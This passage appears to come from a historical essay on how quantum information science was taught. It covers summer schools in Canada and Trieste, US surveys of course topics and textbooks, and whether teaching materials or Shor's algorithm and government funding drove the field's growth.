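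Mosca told students that this approach leads to the same circuit as Shor's. They could check this on Thursday, when Shor outlined the algorithm in a public lecture.

The timetable served computer scientists better than physicists. Nielsen spent three hours on quantum mechanics, but nobody gave a matching introduction to complexity theory. Physicists had to pick it up from other lectures. Tapp, for example, explained the class NP before presenting Lov Grover's search algorithm. Nielsen and Chuang's book was more balanced, with separate introductions for physicists and computer scientists.

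The school went beyond the book in other ways. Cleve spent an hour on communication complexity, which Nielsen and Chuang had left out. This is the study of how much two people must tell each other to compute something from data they hold separately, and Cleve explained when entanglement reduces that amount. Vazirani analysed adiabatic computation, a new proposal in which the computer changes slowly from a simple starting state to one that encodes the answer.

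For her lecture on simulation at the school, Terhal listed Nielsen and Chuang's textbook, five journal articles and three quant-ph preprints as readings. The Fields Institute posted audio or slides of the lectures, so people who had not been in Toronto could follow the course.

They would have missed the conversations during the two-hour lunch and the morning and afternoon breaks each day. But the timetable had no problem sessions, and over about 22 hours of lectures students could easily have felt they understood something without being able to use it. To test their understanding, they still had to go home and do the exercises in the book.

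### The Canadian series after 2001

The Toronto school became the first Canadian Summer School on Quantum Information. By 2010 the series had been held in Toronto, Montreal, Calgary and Waterloo, and by 2013 in Sherbrooke and Vancouver as well.

The 2003 school in Calgary had 25 lectures by ten people, seven of whom had taught in Toronto. Preskill, one of the newcomers, gave three lectures on error correction and cryptography, and Watrous ended the week with open problems. IQST, a Calgary research institute, has all of the lectures on its website under *Videos and slides from the 2003 Quantum Summer School*. Browser video was unreliable at the time, so the institute advised people to download the files first.

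The stated audience for the Canadian summer school on quantum information changed between 2004 and 2013. In 2004 the school was for "select early-stage graduate students", according to the Institute for Quantum Computing's *4th annual Canadian Summer School on Quantum Information (CSSQI)*. In 2006, PIMS's *Sixth Canadian Summer School on Quantum Information Processing* invited a general audience with little or no background. IQST's *The Thirteenth Annual Canadian Summer School on Quantum Information* (2013) used both descriptions.

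The time spent on the basics varied just as much:

| School | Teaching of the basics |
|---|---|
| Toronto, 2001 | Three hours with Nielsen |
| Calgary, 2003 | Two introductory lectures by Cleve and two on mathematical foundations by Watrous |
| Toronto, 2009–10 programme | Half an hour with David Kribs |
| Toronto, 2015 | A morning with Watrous |
| Jouvence, Quebec, 2017 | Students had to know them already |

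The Fields Institute's *Canadian Quantum Information Summer School* promised the basics of established areas as well as new research, but this edition's introduction lasted only half an hour. Students new to qubits would have struggled by mid-morning. The timetable did include two half-hour slots for possible problem sessions.

Lecturers also got more time for their own subjects. In 2013 each of the eight speakers gave three 75-minute lectures, enough to cover the background and then go into depth, according to *Canadian Summer School on Quantum Information*, a report to a sponsor (Barrett, 2013). Austin Fowler used all three of his to teach the surface code, which corrects errors on a flat grid of qubits. Two other speakers taught superconducting circuits, which had no lecture of their own in 2001.

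The 2015 school spent three days on core topics and two on current research. According to the timetable in the Fields Institute's *CSSQI 2015* (2015), four of the five days ended with an open discussion between students and lecturers, usually about 40 minutes long, and the other ended with a reception and student posters.

There was apparently no school in 2016. The sixteenth took place in 2017, and in *Canadian Summer School on Quantum Information*, Gottesman (2017) forwarded an announcement that it would concentrate on recent advances. Students needed to know about qubits, circuits, and basic algorithms and communication protocols before they came, although the series had started by teaching these things.

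This may have been the last edition. Institut quantique, the Sherbrooke research institute whose members ran it, lists its other schools up to 2019 in *Summer schools*. The list includes no later Canadian Summer School, though another university could have hosted one.

By 2026, Canada had schools for students at different levels. The University of Waterloo offered the *Quantum School for Young Students 2026*, which was free for high-school students, and the *Undergraduate School on Experimental Quantum Information Processing 2026*, which gave 30 undergraduates two weeks of lectures and experiments. At a more advanced level, Institut quantique's *AlgoLab Summer School* spent two weeks on fault tolerance, the subject of the chapter that Preskill never typed up. Its slides are in AlgoLab's *Lecture Notes Archive*, except those that speakers did not want to release.

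### Trieste, and schools that became books

A two-week workshop at ICTP in October 2002 was quite different from the Toronto school. Abdus Salam had founded the centre in 1964, largely to support physicists from poorer countries. Rasetti, who had organized the Turin meetings, directed the workshop with David DiVincenzo and the Trieste physicist Giancarlo Ghirardi.

ICTP's *Workshop on Quantum Information and Quantum Computation* began with entanglement, Einstein's argument that quantum mechanics is incomplete, and Bell's inequality. Algorithms first came up on the third day. The timetable included two lectures on superconducting qubits but none with error correction in the title, a topic Knill had taught for two hours in Toronto. Some lecturers may have covered it under another heading. Still, students at these two introductions, held 17 months apart, could have come away with rather different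 ideas of what was central to the field.

Participants in Trieste also presented their own work, fourteen in talks of up to 15 minutes and others on posters. The program included two round-table discussions. Many participants were already doing research on entanglement or quantum optics, so the workshop was partly a school and partly a conference.

The most important difference between the schools was who attended. ICTP's *Final List of Participants* names 71 people of 30 nationalities, including Nigerian, Sudanese, Vietnamese, Pakistani and Colombian, besides the directors and lecturers. One was a computer scientist from Akure in Nigeria, and another wrote for the magazine *American Scientist*. The Canadian school of 2015 listed 63 participants. Of these, 40 gave Canadian institutions and 20 gave foreign ones (15 in the United States, two in Singapore, two in Israel and one in Poland). The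 Canadian list records institutions rather than nationalities, so the students at Canadian universities may have come from anywhere. But someone working in Khartoum or Hanoi clearly had a better chance of attending the school in Trieste than the one in Canada.

ICTP posted notes from many of the lectures. Other schools turned theirs into books. Les Houches, a long-running physics school in the French Alps, published the lectures from its 2003 session on quantum entanglement. A school in South Africa had already published its lectures as a volume in Springer's series *Lecture Notes in Physics*. In the preface, Heiss (2001) writes that the speakers tried to take their audience from beginner's level to the state of the art, and that the participants had more varied backgrounds than at any earlier meeting of the school. A substantial number came from neighbouring countries. Such books give readers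 connected explanations, whereas slides often leave out the reasoning the lecturer gave aloud.

### Research conferences

Conferences attracted more people than schools but taught less, because their audiences mainly want to hear what is new. Despite its name, the Workshop on Quantum Information Processing (QIP) is a research meeting. In January 2001 it drew 150 participants from 24 countries to Amsterdam (Nieland, 2001, *Quantum Computing Pioneers in Amsterdam*). Bennett, Brassard and Vazirani all attended, and four months later they lectured at a school in Toronto, where they could explain the background to an idea.

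QIP offered some teaching for beginners. An early meeting in the series, AQIP99's *Second Workshop on Algorithms in Quantum Information Processing*, began on Monday morning with a tutorial by Mosca on the main quantum algorithms, followed at 10:30 by Bennett's research talk. By 2016, four lecturers were giving ten hours of tutorials over two full days before the conference. This was nearly half the teaching time of the whole Toronto school, but students still had to follow the research talks afterwards.

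Canadian organizers attached research meetings to their summer school. In 2010 they split the school into blocks of five and four days, held a research workshop in between, and automatically registered every student for it (PIMS, *10th Canadian Summer School on Quantum Information*, 2010). Students also had their own conference, which was in its ninth year by 2012, according to the Fields Institute. They could present their work there without competing with established researchers such as Bennett or Shor for a place on the programme.

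### Who could go, and what became of them

The Canadian schools were cheap apart from travel. In 2013 the fee was $50, which included lunches and, for those who registered early, a free room. The Fields Institute's *Canadian Summer School on Quantum Information* (2014) advertised the next school, in Guelph. Registration was free, according to *student summer school and conference*, a message forwarded by Emerson (2014). In 2015 the fee was 120 Canadian dollars, and five nights in a university residence cost about 150 more. Airfares could easily have cost more than both, and the organizers could offer only limited help with travel.

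Places were limited too. The 2010 school had a waiting list, and in 2015 the 20 rooms for men filled up early. Students also had to hear about the school, be free for a week or two, and usually follow lectures in English. Institut quantique's *Quantum Technology*, a 2026 school, formally required intermediate to advanced English. It also counted as a three-credit graduate course, which helped students who had to justify two weeks away from their research.

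Much less is known about what people learned. Barrett reported that 67 people attended the 2013 school, that the lectures were clear, that the students appreciated them and that the event stayed within budget. The report has no test results or information about careers. No organizer of these schools seems to have published a study that followed students after they went home.

ICTP's *Final List of Participants* (2006), from a later school and workshop in Trieste with 153 people, includes four of the 71 participants from the 2002 workshop, all in more senior roles. Lluis Masanes and Wonmin Son returned as speakers, and Fabio Benatti and Roberto Floreanini as directors. Benatti and Floreanini already worked in Trieste in 2002, and Masanes and Son were already studying entanglement, so all four might well have had the same careers without the workshop. Comparing the lists also misses anyone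 who became a researcher but never returned to Trieste.

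## How far university courses agree on content and textbooks

Two surveys of instructors in the United States, about 18 months apart, seem to conflict on whether university courses in quantum information share a canon. In 2021 a team of education researchers found no standard introductory course, but in 2022 the same team found a core of topics that at least 80% of introductory courses included.

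### Fourteen textbooks for 27 courses

In spring 2021 Josephine Meyer, a physics education researcher at the University of Colorado Boulder, and three colleagues wrote to 116 instructors for a survey, which they later circulated at a teaching conference. They received answers about 28 introductory courses, 27 of which had already run, and interviewed six of the instructors. *The interdisciplinary quantum information classroom* reports the results.

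The 27 courses required 14 different textbooks. Only two books were used in more than two courses: David Mermin's *Quantum Computer Science*, which seven instructors assigned, and Nielsen and Chuang's textbook, which six assigned. Nine courses had no required textbook, and some of those instructors had written extensive notes of their own. Although researchers cite Nielsen and Chuang's book often, fewer than a quarter of the courses required it. This is partly because the book was written for beginning graduate students, and only five of the 28 courses were for graduates alone.

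Many instructors complained about the textbooks, although the survey did not ask about their quality. One found every text "either too low level or too high level". Even instructors who used the two leading books generally thought them a poor fit for undergraduates. They found Mermin's too mathematically dense and thought Nielsen and Chuang's required too much physics, despite its introductory chapter on quantum mechanics. Twenty years after DiVincenzo's review, many instructors still wanted the separate undergraduate book he had thought necessary.

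Linear algebra was the most common prerequisite, required in 21 of the 28 courses. Eighteen required no physics and 19 no computer science. Instructors disagreed about how much prerequisites helped. One had dropped the linear algebra requirement after finding no significant difference in how students performed, yet 14 of the 27 instructors who had already taught their courses said that students struggled with linear algebra. Another saw no benefit from a semester of ordinary quantum mechanics, because his university taught it through wave functions. A third doubted that his class used anything from a second programming course, but required it because he wanted students with more practice.

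Two of the instructors Meyer and her colleagues interviewed, whom they call Albert and Franz, both taught undergraduates in computer science departments, but their courses differed widely. Albert said "I don't give a damn about quantum computation, truth be told". He wanted students to learn quantum mechanics, so he skipped most algorithms, taught Bell's inequality, and explained enough about the electric field to show how someone might physically build a controlled-NOT gate. Franz tried to teach as little physics and mathematics as possible and concentrated on algorithms. One instructor had students run circuits on IBM's quantum computers over the internet, while another left programming out as a distraction.

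Meyer and her colleagues concluded that no canonical introductory course existed. The textbook figures support this conclusion, although 27 courses is a small sample. The interviews are weaker evidence of how much courses typically differ, because the team chose its six instructors for their varied backgrounds and students.

### The topics that most courses share

In autumn 2022, Meyer, Passante and colleagues surveyed instructors with a checklist of topics for *Introductory quantum information science coursework at US institutions* (2023). They searched the catalogues of 475 institutions, e-mailed 449 instructors and received 85 replies, 63 of them about introductory courses. For each topic, instructors could say that they taught and tested it, taught it without testing it, reviewed it as prior knowledge, or left it out. The researchers counted every answer except the last as coverage. They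 defined the core as the topics that at least 80% of courses covered, because the percentages had a visible gap near that point.

| Area | Core topics |
|---|---|
| Basic ideas | Qubits, superposition, entanglement, measurement |
| Circuits | Circuit diagrams, the well-known gates, and the fact that a few gates are enough for any computation |
| Algorithms | Deutsch–Jozsa (an extension of Deutsch's problem), Grover's search, the quantum Fourier transform |
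| Communication | Teleportation |
| Other theory | The no-cloning theorem and the EPR paradox, Einstein's argument that quantum mechanics is incomplete |
| Mathematics | Complex numbers, finite-dimensional vector spaces, unitary and Hermitian matrices, inner, outer and tensor products, eigenvalues and eigenvectors |
| Ways of writing and drawing states | Dirac notation, such as \|0⟩, and the Bloch sphere, which shows each state of a qubit as a point on a sphere |

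Every course covered qubits and entanglement, and 98% covered the controlled-NOT and Hadamard gates. All 58 instructors who saw the questions on mathematics used Dirac notation. In 1996 Charles Bennett and Gilles Brassard still used different names for the controlled-NOT, so the field's language has become much more uniform.

Shor's algorithm is missing from the core, even though it brought many of the first researchers into the field. All 22 computer science courses taught it, but only 68% of the other 41 did. In total, 50 of the 63 courses (79%) taught it, one fewer than it needed to be included. The density operator, which John Preskill introduces in the second chapter of his notes, appeared in 68% of courses, and error-correcting codes appeared in 71%. Only a third covered the von Neumann entropy, so most students in these courses did not learn Schumacher's compression theorem.

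Some of the largest differences were between computer science and other departments:

| Topic | Computer science courses | Other courses |
|---|---|---|
| Shor's algorithm | 100% | 68% |
| Outer products (matrices built from two vectors) | 65% | 97% |
| Density operators | 41% | 83% |
| Commutators (which test whether the order of two operations matters) | 30% | 84% |
| Quantum sensing (using quantum systems as precise instruments) | 0% | 34% |

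Physics courses were more likely than others to teach Deutsch's algorithm (100% against 78%) and error-correcting codes (86% against 52%).

Computer science courses were more likely than others to teach Shor's algorithm, probably because of the ordinary arithmetic in it. They were not significantly more likely to teach the quantum Fourier transform, the algorithm's main quantum step. Meyer and colleagues suggest that other departments are less interested in how to get from that step to the factors of a number. Franz taught this arithmetic to his computer science students, but remarked that it had nothing to do with quantum computing.

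The topics covered depended less on the level of the course than on the department. Graduate courses were more likely to cover density operators and entropy, but for every other topic, the shares of graduate and undergraduate courses covering it differed by at most 12 percentage points.

### What the checklist can prove

The journal version of *Introductory quantum information science coursework at US institutions* (2024) explains that the checklist of topics came from answers to the 2021 survey, course syllabuses and the two textbooks that instructors in that survey had assigned most often, Mermin's and Nielsen and Chuang's. The survey that used the checklist is therefore a poor test of whether the books shaped the courses, because instructors could agree only about topics on the list, which the books had helped to determine.

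The percentages are still informative because instructors could reject any topic and often did. Nielsen and Chuang spend a chapter on entropy, which two-thirds of the courses left out. They introduce complexity classes early, but only 49% of courses covered them. The survey also asked at the end for missing topics, and few instructors named any. The results are therefore good evidence that these courses share the core topics. They are weaker evidence that the list is complete, and they cannot show where instructors got the topics.

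A topic counted as covered even if the instructor mentioned it only briefly. Meyer and her colleagues also listed the topics that at least 80% of instructors either tested or expected students to know already. Qubits, entanglement and the basic gates are still on this shorter list, but teleportation, Grover's search, the no-cloning theorem and the Bloch sphere are not. The shorter list is probably closer to what students all know.

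The core is also old. Its most recent result is probably Grover's algorithm, from 1996, so an instructor could have taught all of it before Preskill gave his first course. Franz worried that his curriculum might be 20 years out of date without his knowing it, and said he found research papers hard to read as a non-specialist. But introductory courses in any science mostly teach old results. Aaronson says his undergraduate notes cover the subject as it stood by the late 1990s and early 2000s, with comments on later progress.

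### How the same topics make different courses

The two surveys are compatible because the checklist recorded which topics a course included, while the interviews covered what instructors wanted students to gain from those topics. For example, all six interviewed instructors covered quantum algorithms, so a checklist would not distinguish Franz's course, where they were the main subject, from Albert's, where they were a minor part.

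Courses can also order the same topics differently, even when they use the same book. Mermin's book introduces algorithms in its second chapter and leaves cryptography and teleportation until the last. Aaronson used the book in 2017 but taught cryptography and teleportation in the first third of his course. He then spent several lectures on Bell's inequality and the interpretation of quantum mechanics, and began algorithms in lecture 17 of 29.

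Instructors agree only partly even on notation. *Resource Letter QIE-1* (Meyer, Goorney and colleagues, 2026), an annotated guide to research on quantum information teaching, describes a 2025 study of how 25 instructors represent qubit states. The instructors shared a few standard symbols but little else, especially for states of several qubits. Some used no pictures for those states because they thought the available ones inadequate. The guide also lists a 2026 study in which instructors reflect on a common language for quantum concepts, which they say is still evolving.

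Ordinary quantum mechanics is a useful comparison, because physicists have taught it for many decades. Kruse and colleagues asked their 76 instructors about textbooks as well as the order of topics:

| | Introductory quantum information, 2021 | Ordinary quantum mechanics, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 27 courses | 76 instructors |
| No textbook | 9 (33%) | 5 (7%) |
| Most common textbook | Mermin, 7 (26%) | David Griffiths's *Introduction to Quantum Mechanics*, about 60% |

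Quantum mechanics has a standard textbook, but quantum information does not. Agreement on content is harder to compare because the surveys asked different questions. Among 40 instructors of one-term quantum mechanics courses, at least 80% considered each of 19 topics (out of 84) important, including the hydrogen atom and the harmonic oscillator. But "important" meant that the instructor taught the topic in depth and tested students on it, a much stricter standard than covering it.

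One textbook dominates quantum mechanics courses, but their content still depends partly on whether the instructor starts with spin, a two-state system much like a qubit, or with the wave function. Instructors in both groups agreed on 30 important topics. However, 54% of those who started with spin considered Bell's inequalities important, compared with only 10% of those who started with the wave function.

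Quantum information may never settle on one book to the extent that quantum mechanics has. Quantum mechanics instructors mostly teach physics students who have already taken modern physics, so one book can suit many classes. The quantum information instructors often taught physicists and programmers together, and a quarter of the courses in the 2021 survey were listed in more than one department.

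### Books for different readers

By 2026 newcomers could choose a book to match their background and purpose. Mermin's book suits computer scientists and mathematicians who want to understand algorithms and error correction without studying hardware. Nielsen and Chuang's book covers much more and remains the natural reference for advanced students.

Three other books are for readers who want to specialize. *Classical and Quantum Computation*, by Kitaev, Shen and Vyalyi, starts with the classical theory and suits mathematically confident readers interested mainly in computation. Mark Wilde's *Quantum Information Theory* is for graduate students who want to know how much information a noisy quantum channel can carry. John Watrous's *The Theory of Quantum Information* is the most demanding mathematically and suits readers who want full proofs.

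Aaronson's notes are a gentler choice for undergraduates. They assume only a little linear algebra and some knowledge of algorithms, and he posted them free with problem sets. He warns that they may not prepare readers for research, which he considers the job of a graduate course. A commenter on his post recommended an older set of free notes by Watrous, from which they had first learned quantum computing.

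Terry Rudolph's *Q is for Quantum* requires only arithmetic, so even high-school students can read it. According to the Resource Letter, its notation does not transfer easily to more advanced work. Thomas Wong's free *Introduction to Classical and Quantum Computing* is aimed at undergraduates and people studying alone. Mariia Mykhailova's *Quantum Programming in Depth* (2025) is aimed at people who want to write and test software.

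People without a suitable course nearby can also study online. The German platform OpenHPI has offered a sequence of nine short courses on quantum computing. Qubit by Qubit, an American programme for schools, colleges and workers, had reached more than 22,500 learners by 2023.

Experts do not agree on which introductory books to recommend. *Quantum Undergraduate Education and Scientific Training* (Perron, DeLeone and colleagues, 2021) lists seven, and the Resource Letter lists six textbooks as starting points. Only Rudolph's is on both lists. The earlier list was for first- and second-year students and the later one included advanced books, but a standard introduction would probably have appeared on both. The Resource Letter omits the more specialized books by Kitaev, Shen and Vyalyi, by Wilde, and by Watrous.

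The 2026 Resource Letter also states that instructors have yet to agree on a canonical textbook. Its only citation for this is the 2021 survey, which has the same lead author, Meyer, so the statement does not appear to add newer evidence. Nobody seems to have repeated the textbook question with a larger sample, so a favourite could have emerged since 2021 without being recorded in the research.

### Who can take a course

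Many American students have no quantum information course available to them. Piña, El-Adawy and colleagues (2025) searched the catalogues of 1,456 institutions for *Landscape of Quantum Information Science and Engineering Education*. They found over 500 courses on quantum information, concentrated in universities that grant doctorates, and 61 institutions with degree programmes in the subject. About a third of the institutions had no course that mentioned the word "quantum". The national share is probably higher, because the sample included 82% of the country's doctoral universities but only 10% of its four-year colleges.

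Piña and colleagues also summarize an earlier study by Meyer, Gina Passante and Bethany Wilcox, who used 2019–20 catalogues to identify which institutions offered courses. Research-intensive universities were about nine times as likely as others to offer them. Public institutions were less likely to do so than private ones, particularly in rural areas, and courses became rarer as the share of students receiving federal grants for low-income families rose. After the researchers allowed for these factors, an institution's official status as minority-serving made no significant difference. They concluded that money and expert staff mattered most.

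Of the 59 courses in the 2022 survey with known institutions, 43 were at universities in the highest research category and only eight were at institutions without doctoral programmes. The common core in the surveys is therefore mainly what research universities teach. Most of the studies in the Resource Letter come from the United States and Europe, so there is even less evidence about courses elsewhere.

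Smaller colleges often have too few students for a separate course and nobody trained to teach it. Perron and colleagues, who organized a workshop for such colleges, warn against building a programme around one member of staff. A less demanding option is to add a few topics to an existing quantum mechanics course, though this requires cutting something else. Workshop participants suggested spending less class time on the mathematics of the hydrogen atom. When they voted on what to add, entanglement came first, followed by quantum cryptography and teleportation.

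Piña and colleagues cite an analysis of 56 quantum mechanics syllabuses, which found that half included topics such as quantum computing or teleportation. Students in those courses would learn some of the core topics in quantum information but might never see Grover's algorithm or a full quantum circuit.

### The case for a standard course, and a warning

In their report on the 2021 survey, Meyer and her colleagues expected growing pressure to make courses more alike. They thought that if instructors agreed on topics and goals, authors could write better textbooks and education researchers could develop exercises that worked in more than one university. The Resource Letter argues that it is easier to build good teaching methods into new programmes than to change established ones.

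Common tests are another reason to standardize courses. To find out whether a new teaching method works, an instructor needs to compare classes, and a fixed test is fair only if every class has studied what it covers. Meyer's doctoral thesis describes such a test for first courses, the Quantum Computing Conceptual Survey. She and her colleagues develop these tests, so they have a professional interest in finding a common core.

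But they also warned against standardizing away the field's mixture of disciplines, because they thought courses with different purposes help preserve the variety of thinking that has made quantum information successful. This is plausible, given how much the field gained from combining physics with coding theory, but the survey did not test it, and nobody followed Albert's and Franz's students to see whether their different training led to different ideas. The warning is more convincing as a practical point about students. A course that satisfied every department would have to cover both the arithmetic in Shor's algorithm and the density operator, leaving less time for what each group most needed.

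A more flexible test might avoid some of this conflict. Kruse and colleagues are developing one for quantum mechanics and related subjects, including quantum computing. Instructors will select the topics they teach and receive questions on them from a common bank. Albert and Franz could then each test what they had taught, but researchers could compare their classes only on topics both had selected.

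## Whether the teaching materials made the field grow

Of the 54,598 papers on quantum technology from 1980 to 2018 that Scheidsteger, Haunschild and colleagues (2021), in *Quantum technology 2.0*, counted, 96% appeared in 2000 or later. Nielsen and Chuang's textbook came out in 2000, and John Preskill's lecture notes had been on the web for two or three years. It is tempting to conclude that better teaching made the field grow. That conclusion needs three premises:

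1. Before the late 1990s, the lack of a common introduction kept capable people out of the field or slowed them down.
2. The archive, the notes, the textbook and the schools removed this obstacle.
3. As a result, more people entered the field, or did better work in it, than would have done otherwise.

Nobody seems to have looked for people who tried to enter the field and gave up, though they would provide the best evidence that newcomers were stuck. Nielsen and Chuang write in the preface to their textbook that rapid progress and the mix of disciplines had made it difficult for newcomers to get an overview. The mathematician Michael Freedman agreed in an endorsement that just putting the essential material together had been a challenge. Both statements appear in a book meant to solve the problem and come from people who had learned the subject anyway.

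Testing whether the materials removed the obstacle would require comparing how long similar newcomers took to write their first paper with and without these materials. The available evidence is mostly praise from experts. David Wineland, an experimenter who calls himself "mathematically-impaired", wrote in 2010 that a reader with a modest background in quantum mechanics could start anywhere in the book and grasp the basic ideas. Wineland was not a newcomer himself, since he had helped to build a two-qubit gate five years before the book came out.

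If the teaching materials brought more people into the field, it should have grown fastest in the places, disciplines or topics they served best. Published counts of papers allow a rough test, once the order of events is clear.

### What came before the textbook

Several dates below for experiments and government support come from *The Birth of Quantum Computing*, a chapter in a 2021 book on quantum technology and policy.

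| Year | Research, money and posts | Teaching and access |
|---|---|---|
| 1981 | About 60 researchers discuss physics and computation near Boston, with support from the US Army, the National Science Foundation and IBM | |
| 1985 | David Deutsch defines a quantum computer | |
| 1992 | Turin workshops begin | |
| 1994 | Shor's algorithm (April); US government workshop on quantum computing (August) | quant-ph opens (December) |
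| 1995 | Two-qubit circuit with trapped ions (July); study for the Pentagon's research agency (summer); Shor's error-correcting code (October) | Five introductory articles (October) |
| 1996 | Grover's algorithm; proof that long computations are possible in principle | |
| 1997 | Two teams publish ways to compute with nuclear magnetic resonance | Preskill's course begins |
| 1998 | | Three short introductory books |
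| 2000 | Michael Nielsen joins a new research centre in Queensland (February) | Nielsen and Chuang's textbook |
| 2001 | A seven-qubit machine factors 15 | Toronto summer school (May) |

Nielsen and Chuang's textbook covered a field that had already formed. Shor's and Grover's algorithms, error correction and the first working gate all came before Preskill's first lecture. Nielsen said in 2000 that the field was mature enough for a lasting book, and ten years later he and Chuang wrote that its fundamental questions "had just crystallized out" as they wrote the textbook.

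But the field was still small, and James's review of Nielsen and Chuang described it as "still emerging" in November 2001. The book could have helped the field grow, though it could not have created it. The archive is harder to rule out as an early influence because it opened only eight months after Shor's discovery.

### Counts of papers and authors

Scheidsteger and colleagues include papers on quantum sensing as well as computing, communication and information theory, and divide them into three periods. The table shows the doubling times they calculated up to the end of each period.

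| Period | Papers | Average per year | Doubling time, computing | Doubling time, sensing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–1999 | 2,144 | 107 | 1–2 years | 3–4 years |
| 2000–2011 | 24,322 | 2,027 | 5–6 years | 4–5 years |
| 2012–2018 | 28,132 | 4,019 | 7–8 years | 6–7 years |

These figures give some support to both sides of the argument. The number of papers on quantum computing grew at its fastest rate before the textbook, but the great majority of papers came after it. Fast doubling was easier early on, because a field with ten papers needs only ten more to double.

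Comparing computing with sensing is more useful, because Nielsen and Chuang's book has several chapters on computing and none on sensing. Computing lost its lead over sensing after 2000, when it should have pulled further ahead if the book had driven growth. This suggests that both subjects benefited from something else, such as more money or better control of single atoms. The test is rough, because the two subjects share laboratories and some people in sensing surely read the book.

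*Development of research network on Quantum Annealing Computation and Information* (2022) uses Google Scholar to count papers with "quantum-computing" in the title or abstract. A single exponential curve fits the yearly totals from 1980 to 2021, with a doubling time of about 3.7 years. The graph marks Nielsen and Chuang's book, which it dates to 2002, but the curve has no bend there. This is evidence against a large, lasting jump in the growth rate. A smaller effect, or one that lasted only a few years, could easily be missed in a curve fitted to four decades of data.

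Nielsen thought computer scientists had particular trouble with physicists' introductions to quantum mechanics, so they should have gained the most from the book. Seskir and Aydinoglu (2019) found in *The Landscape of Academic Literature in Quantum Technologies* that about 85% of 49,823 articles were in physics and optics categories. However, they left out conference proceedings, where computer scientists publish much of their work, and did not break the share down by year. Their figure therefore can't show whether more computer scientists entered the field after 2000.

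Papers are also an indirect measure of people. Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues (2008), in *Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields*, counted authors instead and treated a new idea like an infection. Their model sorts researchers into four groups:

- susceptible people, who might take up the idea;
- exposed people, who are learning it but have not yet published;
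- infected people, who publish on it and can pass it on;
- recovered people, who have stopped publishing on it.

The number of authors in quantum computing began growing rapidly in the mid-1990s. In the best-fitting model of this growth, learning takes about 2.4 years on average, and each active author brings in about three more. In the same model, authors stay active for only about ten months, so these estimates should not be taken too literally.

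The model fits the data without any change in 2000, but it also fits without one in 1994, because Bettencourt and colleagues let the pool of potential recruits start growing in 1990, four years before Shor's algorithm. They acknowledge that other models might fit as well. The model can represent a textbook that shortens training. But everyone in it who starts learning eventually publishes, so it can't represent a student who gives up for lack of a textbook, which is the loss that matters most here.

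Bettencourt and colleagues also compared the number of new papers each year with the number of new authors. In the early years, twice as many new authors meant twice as many papers. Later it meant about 2.6 times as many, and they suggest that intense funding and media attention might explain the increase.

They date this change inconsistently. In one place they put it in 1994–95, but in their table it comes when about 1,000 new authors were arriving each year. That seems far too many for 1995, even allowing for their broader databases, because Scheidsteger and colleagues found only 2,144 papers on all of quantum technology up to 1999. If the change came several years later, it could have followed both the teaching materials and Shor's algorithm.

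### Shor's algorithm, government money and new posts

Shor's algorithm, more than anything else, seems to have started the rapid growth. Shor first spoke about his work at Bell Labs on a Tuesday in April 1994, when he could solve only the discrete logarithm problem. That weekend the computer scientist Umesh Vazirani called to say he had heard that Shor could factor numbers. The rumour was wrong about the talk, but Shor had since solved factoring too. Within weeks he received invitations and requests for the paper. Preskill writes that the discovery made interest in quantum computing "skyrocket".

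The algorithm also led to the teaching materials, since Preskill thought he probably would not have taught his course without it. This makes it harder to test whether the materials made the field grow. If the algorithm both attracted researchers and persuaded people to write introductions, the numbers of researchers and introductions would rise together even if nobody learned much from the introductions.

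Error correction probably made the field a safer choice for a student, but no study separates its effect from that of Shor's algorithm.

The algorithm threatened widely used codes, so it also attracted government money. The US standards agency held a workshop in August 1994, and a discussion there led to the two-qubit circuit of July 1995. That summer JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, studied quantum computing with money from the Pentagon's research agency. It recommended a programme to look for uses beyond Shor's algorithms and proposed seeding research in several communities. An official quoted by AFCEA, a military communications and electronics association, said his programme began work in the mid-1990s.

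According to MeriTalk, Gil Herrera, head of research at the National Security Agency, has said that the agency funded "hundreds if not thousands of PhD students" in quantum and related fields over nearly 30 years. He also credited the agency's money for most of the major advances in quantum computing. NIST, the standards agency, also says it played a big role in "jump-starting" the field. Both agencies have an interest in making these claims. Still, even a few hundred funded doctorates would directly add researchers to the field, whereas a textbook can only make PhD places easier to fill.

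Money without a clear purpose had achieved much less. The army helped pay for the 1981 meeting where Richard Feynman proposed simulating physics with a quantum computer, but little happened for more than a decade afterward. *The Birth of Quantum Computing* notes that Russian work by R. P. Poplavskii and Yuri Manin, published in 1975 and 1980, apparently led to no conferences or investment in Russia. The Soviet Union differed from the United States in too many ways for a clean comparison, but the Russian case suggests that an important idea will not build a field by itself.

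In *Why was so much spent on quantum computers before they even existed?*, Crease reports the historian Susannah Glickman's explanation for this spending in the United States. Part of it is the familiar argument that a country must invest in new technology or lose power to its rivals, which supporters of semiconductors had used successfully for decades. The other part is the extraordinary promises that scientists made for quantum computers, and neither part depends on how well the subject was taught.

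Glickman also found researchers in the field unusually keen to document their own history, and warned that this can hide dead ends and encourage exaggeration. Much of the evidence about the 1990s comes from such people, including Shor and Preskill, so their agreement that Shor's algorithm changed everything deserves some caution. The government workshop of August 1994 is firmer evidence, because its organizers judged at the time that the discovery mattered.

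New research posts also came before the textbook. When the University of Queensland announced the book, Nielsen was already working in its new Special Research Centre for Quantum Computer Technology, so the centre had funding before students could buy his book.

Money and teaching were overlapping causes, though. A defence grant paid for the year in which Alexei Kitaev taught with Preskill, and Nielsen and Chuang's acknowledgements name several US agencies. Some of the government's influence on the field probably came through the notes and the book. Crediting a fixed share of the growth to money and the rest to teaching makes little sense, because a funded student needed both a salary and teaching materials.

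### Kuhn's textbooks and Kaiser's diagrams

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn argued that textbooks come after a science has settled its basic questions. They present the accepted results, leave out most of the disputes that led to them, and train students largely through standard problems. Students who solve the same problems learn to see new ones in the same way.

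Nielsen and Chuang's book fits Kuhn's account in its timing and method. It came out after the main results, and a student who works through the teleportation circuit or the three-qubit code learns a way of reasoning that applies to many other cases. But the book was less settled than the textbooks Kuhn described. It included unsolved research problems, a conjecture that later proved false, and a history section in each chapter. Many of its readers had already trained in another discipline, and university courses never adopted it as their single standard text. Kuhn was also explaining how textbooks keep a science together rather than how it gains members.

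David Kaiser's history of Feynman diagrams deals more directly with how newcomers learn. Feynman introduced the diagrams in the late 1940s to organize calculations about interacting particles. *Physics and Feynman's Diagrams* describes them as a tool that was meant to rescue one troubled theory and went on to transform physics. They were hard to learn from reading. Slides for an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture quote a letter of May 1953 in which the physicist Schiff assures Teller, another physicist, that his student understands the diagrams and has used them in a dissertation.

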